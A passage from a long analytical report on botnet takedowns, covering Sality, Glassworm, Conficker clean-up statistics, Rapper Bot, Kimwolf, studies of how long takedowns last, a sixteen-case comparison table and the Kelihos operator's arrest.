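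CrowdStrike started with the reachable bots. Every 40 minutes each bot checked whether its peers were still online, and CrowdStrike used these checks to invalidate the real peers and replace them with sinkholes. It describes the method only as "protocol-level manipulation", so it may or may not be the port number flaw that Rossow and colleagues had found. For machines behind routers, CrowdStrike waited until they contacted a sinkhole, then cleared their peer lists. The 2013 study had found no way to do this. Tillmann Werner, who had worked on that study and was now at CrowdStrike, called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

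The bots might still have had old instructions to download malware from certain web addresses, so the authorities also targeted those addresses. The last instructions listed only nine addresses, seven for the older network and two for the newer one. Police seized domains in the United States and acted against others in Europe.

CrowdStrike says that all the infected machines now contact its sinkholes and describes the botnet as irrecoverable, Kapko reports. There is good reason to believe this, since Sality had no backup channel and a bot with no working peers cannot find new ones. But CrowdStrike ran the operation itself and made the claim the day after. The malware that Sality had already installed still works on those machines. Rossow and colleagues had warned that an operator could use such programs to reconnect the bots, so defenders need to check what each program can do. Police have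 announced no arrests, and CrowdStrike believes the operator is in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The Record notes that a new botnet remains possible.

### Why one flaw was enough

A peer-to-peer botnet works only if all its machines follow the same rules, so a flaw in the rules exists on every one of them. Having no central server therefore did not make these networks invulnerable. It replaced a search for servers with a search for flaws, which requires specialists who can take the protocol apart and test an attack without alerting the operator. (AI agents that share no fixed protocol may not offer defenders any such common flaw.)

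How long a flaw remains usable depends on whether the operator can send out a fix. ZeroAccess's operators sent one through the botnet itself, and Symantec, which had spent more than three months preparing, lost half of its targets. Sality's operator could not do the same, so a protocol from 2008 was still open to attack in 2026. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep a flaw secret until they are ready to use it, although secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the work or helping.

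Operators can also control a botnet through several protocols at once. Glassworm, a botnet that stole software developers' passwords, had four separate command channels: a blockchain, Google Calendar, rented servers and the peer-to-peer directory of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026). The operators could have used any remaining channel to send the bots new instructions, so CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four at once, at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). Glassworm had been active since early 2025, so this takedown came after little more than a year, while Sality's peer-to-peer network had run for 18 years.

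## What happens to the infected machines afterwards?

Sality's bots now contact CrowdStrike's sinkholes instead of their operator, but they are as easy to infect as before. Takedowns usually don't fix the flaw or weak password that let the malware in. Even the uninstallers that police sent to Emotet's and Qakbot's bots did not prevent later infections. Reinfection can be quick. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations that had cleaned Conficker off their machines and found it back after a reboot.

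Owners could fix the security hole, but they rarely know about it because an infected router or television box usually keeps working. Rival criminals are more likely to notice it. A router or camera can often belong to only one botnet at a time, so a takedown may remove the only thing keeping rival botnets out.

### Six years of Conficker data

The most detailed evidence on clean-up comes from Conficker. Its author abandoned it early, so later changes in the number of infections mostly reflect what the owners of infected machines did. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared 62 countries using the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014.

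The researchers first had to deal with changing IP addresses. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was. They instead counted the addresses seen each hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. An hourly count misses every machine that is switched off, but it can still show how fast the total is falling. They left out India, where many customers share an address, and Malaysia, where the data fluctuated too much.

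Infections followed a similar course almost everywhere. They rose until the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, in most countries around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the decline as

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number of bots at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, or 37% a year. At a constant rate, the times to halve and to fall by 90% would be:

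| Country | Decline per year | Time to halve | Time to fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 23% | 2.7 years | 8.9 years |
| Median | 37% | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Fast | Over 50% | Under 1 year | Under 3.3 years |

Nearly a million machines still had Conficker after six years. Some of the decline in infections came from people replacing old computers rather than cleaning them. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems Conficker infected, so people with infected machines were apparently less likely than others to upgrade.

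### Did national clean-up programmes help?

Several countries had programmes meant to speed this up. A national centre typically collected the addresses of infected machines and passed them to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. The customers could then get help from a website or call centre. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programmes by late 2011, and Finland had run one since 2005.

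Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster. The difference in their rates of decline had a p-value of 0.54, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

The programmes targeted the right networks. In 2010, between 64% and 89% of the Conficker bots in these countries were on consumer internet providers' networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands told the researchers that they had sent Conficker data to the providers. Perhaps the providers did not act on it because the botnet no longer had an operator and seemed harmless. If so, many customers never received a warning, and the study is better evidence about the providers' reluctance than about whether warnings work.

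Providers that ignored Conficker were ignoring customers who were unusually likely to also have GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, about 284,000 of the 1.9 million addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's, an overlap of 15%. Changing addresses may have inflated that figure, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even 6% is high, because only a small share of all broadband subscribers had either infection.

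Differences between countries had more to do with digital development and software piracy. An index of development and the piracy rate together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows system. With development held equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear of losing the use of their software, although Microsoft said it gave them security updates too.

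### From Rapper Bot to Aisuru

Nobody was using the botnet that Conficker's machines belonged to, but a takedown in August 2025 released devices that other criminals wanted immediately. McMillan (2025) reported in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, a Wall Street Journal article, that the operation had freed as many as 95,000 devices.

The botnet, Rapper Bot, consisted mainly of digital video recorders and home routers. Customers paid to use it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, it regularly used 65,000 to 95,000 devices and had launched more than 370,000 attacks since April. On 6 August investigators searched the alleged administrator's home, and the Defense Criminal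 Investigative Service, which investigates crimes against the US military, took control of the botnet. The newspaper's headline wrongly suggests that the FBI took control. By 19 August the companies helping the investigation had reported no further attacks.

The operation had contained Rapper Bot, but the devices were still vulnerable. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, told the newspaper that criminals tried to take them over "as fast as possible". A rival botnet called Aisuru got more than a quarter of them, or about 24,000 if all 95,000 were available. Aisuru had earlier seemed to shrink while Rapper Bot was growing, according to the criminal complaint cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

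Aisuru soon launched attacks much larger than Rapper Bot's, which had commonly measured two to three terabits per second. How much the captured devices contributed depends on Aisuru's size, and estimates of that vary widely. McMillan describes networks like Aisuru as typically having tens of thousands of machines, so the 24,000 captured devices would have been a large share. But Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate that Aisuru had one to four million. If they are right, the captured devices were at most 2.4% of the total, and Aisuru would have been enormous without the takedown.

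### The action of March 2026

Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru that infected Android devices, appeared in October 2025. Its operators reached devices behind home routers by abusing residential proxy services, which already had access to people's home networks. By January Kimwolf had infected more than two million Android television devices, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. The security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness in the proxy services on 2 January 2026. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that several other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices.

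On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had infected more than three million devices and issued over 300,000 attack commands, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the people suspected of running the botnets. The aim was to cut the botnets' communications, prevent new infections and limit further attacks.

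The department announced no plan to clean the devices. If their owners fixed or replaced them at Conficker's median rate, about 1.9 million would still be vulnerable a year later. This estimate is rough because television boxes and cameras may have longer or shorter lifespans than office computers, and some never receive updates.

### What has taken their place?

A competing botnet was active before the police acted. On 18 March, researchers at Deepfield, Nokia's network analysis division, described a new botnet on tens of thousands of Android television boxes. It infected them through a debugging feature exposed to the internet and removed other criminals' malware. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) traces it to Mirai, whose source code has been public since 2016. FastNetMon sells protection against DDoS attacks, so it benefits when customers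 believe the threat will return, but later events support its view that the cycle continues.

In August researchers reported Evooo1Bot, another descendant of Mirai, which turns infected devices into proxies (Poireault, 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*). The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) describes a botnet that sells its victims' bandwidth through legitimate sharing apps. Researchers estimated in November that it had more than 100,000 active devices a day. It is unclear how many machines in these newer botnets once belonged to the four that police disrupted. None of the newer botnets appears to be as large as Kimwolf was.

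Attack figures since the March takedown are mixed. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites against DDoS attacks, blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 in the third quarter and suggested that the takedown might explain the fall. This is doubtful, because the number rose sixfold in the quarter right after the takedown and was still nearly twice its first-quarter level in the third. Cloudflare links an earlier fall in total attack traffic, after a peak in April, to a different police campaign, Operation PowerOFF, which targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services.

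Small attacks became much more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier. Nearly all were below one gigabit per second, though that is enough to overwhelm an ordinary website.

Companies with other customers saw different trends. The security firm Link11 recorded 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, although the strongest attacks set new records (Woollacott, 2026, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*). The Russian firm StormWall saw no improvement in Russia after the March takedown (CNews, 2026, *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками*).

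### Which remedies work?

Notices from internet providers have the weakest record. The national programmes had disappointing results, and two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught Conficker again soon after removing it. Licensing rules also prevented the providers from handing out a removal tool, so they had to send customers to various websites. Both providers had relatively low infection peaks, which the researchers take as a sign that the providers' efforts helped. But the researchers were speaking to people already active in botnet clean-up, so these two providers were probably more diligent than most.

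Finland is a more encouraging example. Its regulator, national computer emergency team and main providers have worked together since 2005, and its infection rates have been consistently low. This sustained cooperation may be the reason, as the researchers suggest. But other wealthy countries also had low peak infection rates without any programme, so Finland's rates might have been low anyway.

A provider can also quarantine an infected customer by restricting the connection until the machine is clean, which is much harder to ignore than an email. Asghari and colleagues mention quarantine but did not measure it separately, so the poor results of the national programmes are not evidence against it. A few large companies could reach many machines this way. According to KrebsOnSecurity, most of Aisuru's attack traffic in October 2025 came from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast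 and Verizon. But a provider usually sees one address for a whole household, so the customer has to work out whether the router, a camera or the television box is infected, and may lose the connection for every device in the meantime.

The Conficker study gives more support to automatic updates, because they do not depend on the owner noticing anything. If every machine had installed Microsoft's patch automatically, the first version of the worm could not have spread. The link between piracy and infection also suggests that updates matter, although high-piracy countries may differ in other ways the researchers did not measure. The researchers recommend turning security updates on by default and delivering them to unlicensed copies too. But updates are better at preventing infections than at ending them, because malware can block updates, as Conficker did.

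For household devices, somebody also has to make the manufacturer supply the updates. Product security rules could require this, and could ban weaknesses such as the open debugging feature on the television boxes. They might also have to keep some products off the market, because some manufacturers' updates can't be trusted. In the XCPE case, the boxes' manufacturer created and ran the botnet, according to *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet of 1.3 Million Android Devices* (Arghire, 2026).

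These cases are a good argument for such rules but do not show how much the rules would achieve. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, told CyberScoop that botnets are growing because more people are "buying weird internet-connected stuff". Rules could change what those people buy next but would do little about the boxes already in their homes. If those boxes disappear as slowly as Conficker did in the median country, a tenth of them would still be there after five years.

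## How often do takedowns last?

Most of the botnets and malware services described so far came back within a year, though several were much weaker. But these are well-known cases, and the evidence on them comes largely from people who took part. Four groups of researchers have measured the effects of takedowns more systematically, using records of domain lookups, spam, malware downloads and DDoS attacks. The effects they found usually lasted weeks, and some takedowns had no measurable effect.

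### How much did defenders miss?

A takedown can fail because defenders overlook some of the botnet's domains. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for finding the missed domains. The system starts with the domains listed in a court order and a record of past lookups at a large North American internet provider. It then identifies the IP addresses those domains pointed to in the week before the takedown, and the other domains that pointed to the same addresses. Many of these other domains are harmless, because one server can host thousands of unrelated websites, so the researchers looked mainly at domains that known malware contacts or that have a bad reputation score. They also ran the malware in a laboratory, blocked its usual servers and recorded what it did next.

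They then compared daily lookups for these wider sets of domains with lookups for the domains defenders had taken. In Microsoft's September 2011 action against Kelihos, the ratio for malware-linked domains was 0.9, so the company had found nearly all the domains that researchers already associated with malware. In a March 2012 action against a botnet built with the Zeus kit, the ratio was about 0.6 for malware-linked domains but 2.2 for those with a bad reputation.

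The worst result came from Microsoft's September 2012 action against the Nitol botnet. The company took over the name server for everything under 3322.org and redirected the subdomains it considered malicious. Malware-linked domains on the same infrastructure received almost 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft redirected. Microsoft also had to answer lookups for the subdomains it left alone, so criminals who used those had a more reliable service than before.

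These ratios are rough because a bad reputation score does not prove that a domain is malicious, and lookups do not directly count infected machines. Even a complete takedown may not last. Nadji and colleagues considered the Kelihos takedown largely successful, yet new variants soon appeared. The malware's peer-to-peer backup channel may have helped.

The same team examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and judged that defenders could stop 42 of them by acting only against their domains. Twenty-five of those had no backup plan, and the other 17 had only a fixed list of extra domains. This is encouraging for containment, but an operator who loses every domain can still build a new botnet. The result is also old, and later malware such as Glassworm uses channels that no registry controls.

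### Did spam fall?

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, measures the effect of takedowns on spam between 2005 and 2014. The data came from a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody has used or published, so everything it receives is spam. The trap received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million IP addresses. The researchers matched those addresses to 260 internet providers in 60 countries and calculated the number of spam-sending addresses per customer at each provider.

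Spam levels vary so much that a fall after a takedown may be due to chance. At one Pakistani provider, the level rose more than 800-fold in a week. The researchers therefore built a statistical model to predict each provider's spam level from its level the previous week, national income, the provider's position in the network and other factors. They added a term for each of the first weeks after a takedown. If β_j is the term for week j, the estimated change in that week is e^(β_j) − 1, and the cumulative change is e^(Σβ_j) − 1.

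Of the 12 events tested, six reduced spam in the first week, but only three still reduced it after six weeks. The table lists every event that reduced spam at either point.

| Event | Date | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | November 2008 | −17% | +45% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | Not significant | −4% |
| Bredolab | October 2010 | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock | March 2011 | −20% | −14% |
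| Coreflood | April 2011 | −7% | +14% |
| Grum | July 2012 | −11% | +49% |
| Virut | January 2013 | −22% | +114% |

McColo was a hosting company that several spam botnets relied on, including Srizbi. After its disconnection, spam recorded by a single trap fell to 83% of the expected level and then rose to 145%, an increase of about 75% from the low point. The takedown is unlikely to have caused all of that increase. The model can't separate the effect of a takedown from that of other events in the same weeks, and a single trap may mostly record the activity of a few gangs. Other observers reported that spam fell by about two thirds after the disconnection, far more than this trap recorded.

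The two largest lasting reductions, for Bredolab and Rustock, followed the physical seizure of servers. Edwards and colleagues note the pattern but do not claim that seizure was the reason, and two cases are too few to tell. They found no significant effects after the sixth week for any of the 12 takedowns.

A global fall in spam can also hide local increases. Six weeks after the Bredolab action, spam from Czech providers had nearly doubled. After Grum, spam fell in South America and rose in most other places. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that operators who lose machines in one region may look for new ones elsewhere.

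Spam declined greatly over the decade, but Edwards and colleagues think takedowns were probably not the main reason. Their model places one turning point in December 2010, when email filters were improving, and another in June 2012. Between those dates, researchers identified a handful of banks that processed most payments for goods advertised by spam, and Visa tightened its rules for merchants. Spammers complained that they could no longer find reliable card processing. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that these payment problems reduced spam, which would fit the argument of Georgoulias and colleagues that defenders have neglected the business side of botnets.

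### Did people download less malware?

Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations for a year after police and security companies acted against them in late 2015. Their data came from 12 million users of Symantec's products and covered 81.5 million downloads on 53 days, one day a week. Each record contained the file, the server it came from and the program that fetched it.

The three responded very differently. Dridex, which stole banking passwords, grew during a 60-day sinkhole operation and kept growing until the end of February 2016. It used delivery servers in up to 35 countries, and its use of American servers rose even though American police were leading the action against it. Its operators may have been retaliating or making up for expected losses. The sinkhole may also have covered only the servers that controlled infected machines, not those that delivered the malware. Dridex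 declined from March, but the reason is unclear from the data.

Dorkbot, a worm that stole data and installed other malware, used fewer servers for a short time after police seized part of its infrastructure, but downloads hardly changed. Its operators had been moving between servers in different countries before the takedown and continued to do so afterwards.

Upatre, the loader that had once installed Gameover Zeus, declined sharply for several weeks after Russian police arrested members of the group behind Dyre, the banking malware that Upatre mainly delivered at the time. In April 2016 Upatre's operators switched from abused email services to generated domains, and the researchers counted 139 of these domains on one day. The switch could be the kind of adaptation that makes a later takedown harder, but it came five months after the arrests and may have had another cause.

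The study's data begin only days before the main action against Dridex and about two months before the one against Dorkbot, so they give little indication of normal activity before the takedowns. The study is therefore better evidence of how operators behaved after a takedown than of what the takedown caused.

### Two rounds against attack services

The best measurements of how long takedowns last concern booters, websites that rent out DDoS attacks. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December.

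Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good data because some of them had helped police rank the targets. The seized domains led to a web page the researchers ran, so they could count visitors. They used four sources to measure attacks: two networks of decoy servers that recorded attempts to misuse them in attacks, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the attack totals that many booters published.

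Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, half of them within 42 hours. Operators who had been through both rounds had learned to prepare, and half of them had a working site within an hour of registering a new domain.

But most customers did not move to the new sites. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and the replacements settled at about 5,000, a loss of 80–90% by the researchers' estimate. The new addresses usually resembled the old ones, and booters announced them on Telegram, but many customers apparently never looked there or decided that the sites were no longer safe.

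Attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks recorded by one set of decoys fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000. These drops may overstate the seizures' effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The May seizures had no significant effect on attacks in any of the sources.

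The number of attacks recovered even though the returning sites stayed small. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both rounds, and new booters opened. Counting only visitors to the seized sites would have made the operation look far more successful than it was.

The campaign also targeted customers. British police had set up fake booters that warned anyone who tried to register, which received 7,001 visits in two months. On the forum the researchers studied, users became less likely to describe booters as legal and more likely to worry about arrest. Some operators left the business, and two offered their source code or domains for sale.

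An earlier British campaign used search advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018 to warn people that DDoS attacks were illegal. It cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

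### Operation Endgame

Police have responded to these returns by acting more often and against several targets at once. Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with simultaneous attacks on Trickbot and other loaders, and further actions have followed.

The campaign returned to some of the same targets a year later. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that in May 2025 police in seven countries took down about 300 servers belonging to seven malware families, including Qakbot and, again, Trickbot. In November 2025 they dismantled the infrastructure of an infostealer, a botnet and a remote access trojan (a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer). Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) links that infrastructure to infections on hundreds of thousands of computers.

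The June 2026 action targeted malware used at successive stages of an attack. SocGholish infected websites and then their visitors, Amadey loaded further malware, and StealC stole passwords. The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware Network Disrupted, 27M Stolen Credentials Recovered* (2026) reports that Europol wanted to disrupt the "assembly lines" of cybercrime. Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* reports that more than 100 SocGholish control servers went offline. Microsoft and more than a dozen other private organisations took part.

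Five months later, police in nine countries acted again and took 235 servers and 257 domains from criminals. CastleRAT, a remote access trojan known since 2025, lost 120 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*). The loader Gootloader lost 14 servers and 218 domains, and police cleaned 681 websites it had infected. StealC lost 102 servers in what *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes as a continuation of the June seizures. Europol announced no arrests in this round (VPNLab.io, 2026, *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*).

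The gap between these five actions shrank from twelve months to between five and seven. Besides disabling servers, police cleaned websites, froze cryptocurrency and passed stolen passwords to services that alert the victims. StealC is the best test of the new approach so far, and the result is mixed. Its operators rebuilt in less than five months, but police took only five months to find and seize the new network. Many earlier targets went years between actions or never faced a second.

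No independent study has yet measured Endgame's effect on crime. The available market figures are not encouraging. Flashpoint recorded a rise in infostealer infections for the first half of 2026, after the November 2025 action. However, the June action came too late to affect those figures much, and the rise might have been steeper without Endgame.

### Sixteen cases compared

The table below covers the main takedowns whose aftermath is at least partly known. It leaves out the actions of November 2026, which are too recent to assess, and PlugX, because its operators had already abandoned the server that French researchers took over. A recognisable successor counts as a return.

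| Target | First appeared | Action | What defenders cut | Arrests at the time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | By 2008 | November 2008 | Servers, and new domains for two weeks | None known | 2 weeks |
| Conficker | November 2008 | February 2009 | Nearly all domains of versions A and B | None | None after May 2009 |
| Waledac | December 2008 | February 2010 | 277 domains and the peer-to-peer channel | None | Within 10 months, as Kelihos |
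| Rustock | 2006 | March 2011 | Servers in seven US cities and fallback domains | None | None |
| Kelihos | Late 2010 | September 2011 | Nearly all known domains | None | Within 6 months, as a new variant |
| ZeroAccess | 2009 | July and December 2013 | A quarter to a third of the bots, then the fraud servers | None known | About 3 months after the December action |
| GameOver Zeus | September 2011 | May 2014 | The peer-to-peer network and backup domains | None, alleged leader indicted | Little more than a month |
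| Trickbot | Late 2016 | October 2020 | 94% of known servers | None | Within days |
| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | Control of all three botnets | Not all operators | Nearly 10 months |
| Qakbot | 2007 or 2008 | August 2023 | Control of the whole botnet | None | 3.5 months |
| Lumma Stealer | Late 2022 | May 2025 | About 2,300 domains and the central command structure | None | Weeks |
| Rapper Bot | By April 2025 | August 2025 | Control of the whole botnet | Alleged administrator charged | None known |
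| Kimwolf | October 2025 | March 2026 | Domains and servers, share unknown | Police targeted suspects | Too early |
| Glassworm | Early 2025 | May 2026 | All four command channels | None known | Too early |
| StealC | By 2025 | June 2026 | Servers, share unknown | None known | Under 5 months |
| Sality | 2003 | August 2026 | All infected machines, according to CrowdStrike | None | Too early |

Ten of the 16 threats returned, at least six of them within four months. Three had not returned after more than a year. The other three takedowns are less than nine months old, which is too recent to count them as lasting, since Emotet took nearly ten months to return. Excluding those three, about three quarters of the threats (10 of 13) returned.

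Even the three botnets that did not return are only qualified successes. Conficker's author still had a working channel when he stopped, nobody knows why Rustock's operators gave up, and a rival took more than a quarter of Rapper Bot's devices. Only the Rapper Bot takedown coincided with charges against an alleged administrator, and one case is too little evidence to judge the effect of arrests.

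More complete takedowns did not reliably last longer. The operators of Qakbot, Emotet and GameOver Zeus all lost their whole networks and still came back. How long a takedown lasted depended heavily on whether the operators wanted to continue and had kept their code and customers.

The 13 threats in the table whose first appearance is known at least roughly ran for a median of about two years and eight months before anyone acted against them. Some faced action much sooner, including Conficker, which a coalition opposed within three months, and Kimwolf, which police disrupted after five months.

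### What the count leaves out

These 16 cases are not a random sample. They are famous because the botnets were large, the methods were new or the threat came back, and journalists are more likely to write about a return than about a small botnet that disappeared quietly. That probably makes takedowns look less durable than they are. But police and companies have little reason to publicise an operation that failed on the first day, so the worst failures may be missing too. USENIX's *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014), the announcement of a conference session led by Antonakakis, said that only a handful of takedowns could be objectively evaluated. Researchers have measured more takedowns since then, but still only a small share of the total.

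Malware can return under a new name without being recognized. Researchers connected Kelihos to Waledac and Remus to Lumma because the code was similar, but this method fails when a gang writes new software. Counting malware names also misses groups that carry on without a large botnet, as the Qakbot group did.

A yes-or-no count of returns also ignores size. It counts ZeroAccess, Emotet and Qakbot, which were much weaker when they came back, the same as Trickbot and Lumma, which returned to the top of the rankings.

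The hardest part of judging a takedown is that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The booter study comes closest because it compares December 2022 with the previous December, and that comparison weakens the study's headline result. Most of the 16 cases have no such comparison. Lumma's decline in September 2025 could be mistaken for a delayed effect of the May seizures, but it coincided with the exposure of its alleged operators. It is just as easy to underestimate a takedown's effect, since a botnet that returned to its old size might have been twice as large if nobody had intervened.

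### Is repetition pointless?

Critics have good evidence that takedowns achieve little. Booter operators needed an hour to put a replacement site online, and seizing a domain barely disrupts someone that well prepared. The second round of seizures had no measurable effect on attacks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the result in May 2023 may have been weak partly because repeated actions select for the most committed criminals, since the ones who give up easily leave after the first.

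If a round of seizures cuts attacks by 30% for only six weeks, one round a year prevents about 3.5% of the year's attacks (0.30 × 6/52). Four equally effective rounds would prevent about 14%, or less if later rounds work less well, as the May seizures did. Good timing can increase the benefit. Police usually act against booters before Christmas, when more people are playing games and a few weeks with fewer attacks matter more than at other times of the year.

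Some takedowns lasted much longer. Emotet was absent for nearly ten months after a 29-month German investigation, which is about three months of police work for each month of relief. That still seems worthwhile, because the takedown interrupted a main route to ransomware.

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey argued that court orders set criminals back even when they return, and the same argument supports repeated takedowns. The booters, for example, lost 80–90% of their visitors. A second takedown should also take police less work, because they already know the malware and the people behind it. StealC's two takedowns in five months are consistent with this but do not prove it.

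Takedowns use up defenders' resources too. The RCMP's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026) reports that a Vancouver police team, one of many involved, assigned programmers, analysts, investigators and project managers to the June 2026 action. No one has published the figures needed to compare what such an operation costs the police with what it costs the criminals, so the claim that repeated takedowns wear criminals down is reasonable but unproven.

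The evidence better supports a modest aim. Vu and colleagues think steady pressure could make booters less reliable, harder to advertise and harder to trust, though they do not expect police to eliminate them. Attacks would then come from a limited number of skilled people instead of anyone with a few dollars, which the researchers would consider a significant success. Police can't achieve that by seizing domains every few years, because operators now replace them in less than two days.

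## How much does arresting the operators matter?

Seizing a botnet's domains leaves its operators free to set up new ones, so some researchers have argued that only arrests can end a botnet. In March 2012, after defenders took over the Kelihos spam botnet for the second time in six months, an employee of the security company Damballa called such operations a delaying tactic. Removing the criminals at the top was "the only way", according to CircleID's *Kelihos is dead. Long live Kelihos* (2012). In Dark Reading's *Deja Vu*, Jerry Tubbs of the monitoring company Unveillance compared a takedown without arrests to seizing criminals' guns but leaving them free to find more.

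Kelihos disappeared only after police arrested its operator. But other botnets have ended without an arrest, and some malware has persisted after its creators were convicted.

Arresting a botnet operator removes someone whose skills, passwords and contacts the business needs. It can also give police evidence, encryption keys and sometimes a cooperative witness. It may frighten other criminals into stopping, or make them wary of partners who could now be working for the police. Some of these effects require a person to arrest, which matters for AI agents.

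### Kelihos

Peter Levashov, a Russian from St Petersburg, admitted running three botnets in succession, Storm, Waledac and Kelihos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Who Operated Kelihos Botnet Pleads Guilty*. He rented them to spammers. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reports that he charged $200 for a million advertising emails and $500 for a million phishing emails. Levashov also moderated a Russian forum for spammers, where he could advertise his services and watch his rivals.

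Defenders took over Kelihos four times by filling the bots' address lists with false peers, according to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*. After each of the first three takeovers, its operator, Levashov, built a new botnet from scratch by paying other criminals to infect machines. Kaspersky, which helped with the first two takeovers, reported a new botnet within four months of the first. Sophos reported that rebuilding after the second took about a week.

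| Takeover | Arrest | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | No | Researchers reported a second botnet in January 2012 |
| March 2012 | No | Third botnet after about a week |
| 2013 | No | Last version, active from that summer |
| April 2017 | Yes | No new version |

The malware's author learned from these defeats. Later versions had several layers of encryption and a blocklist of suspicious addresses that bots were not to contact. Kelihos also required the operator's digital signature on any new list of control servers. But like other peer-to-peer botnets, it did not require one on ordinary peer addresses, so CrowdStrike could still take over the network.

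Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona on 7 April 2017, and the takeover of his Kelihos botnet began the next day. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017) reports that the operation captured the whole peer-to-peer network, disrupted the servers behind it and redirected the backup domains. Court orders also let the authorities block any commands the operator sent to regain control, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*.

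Levashov's arrest was probably the main reason his botnet did not come back. He had already lost his bots three times and bought new ones, and he could have done so again if he had stayed free. The 2017 operation was also very thorough, which may be part of the reason, but GameOver Zeus returned after a similarly thorough operation that left its alleged leader free.

CrowdStrike thinks someone other than Levashov wrote the malware. If so, the code and at least one person who understood it remained after his arrest, yet nobody revived the botnet. The business had lost the man with the customers, suppliers and reputation. Criminal forums also banned Levashov's accounts soon after the arrest, which removed his old posts and contact details.

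Spammers could still switch to other providers. Three days after the arrest, one of Levashov's main competitors advertised his own services in a forum thread about it. Another botnet, CraP2P, began sending the dating and stock-fraud spam that Kelihos had sent. The arrest therefore ended Kelihos but may not have reduced total spam by as much as Kelihos had been sending.

Levashov's arrest also came late. He had been running botnets since the late 1990s, and the last version of Kelihos had operated for nearly four years. Police caught him only when he left Russia.

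### Bredolab

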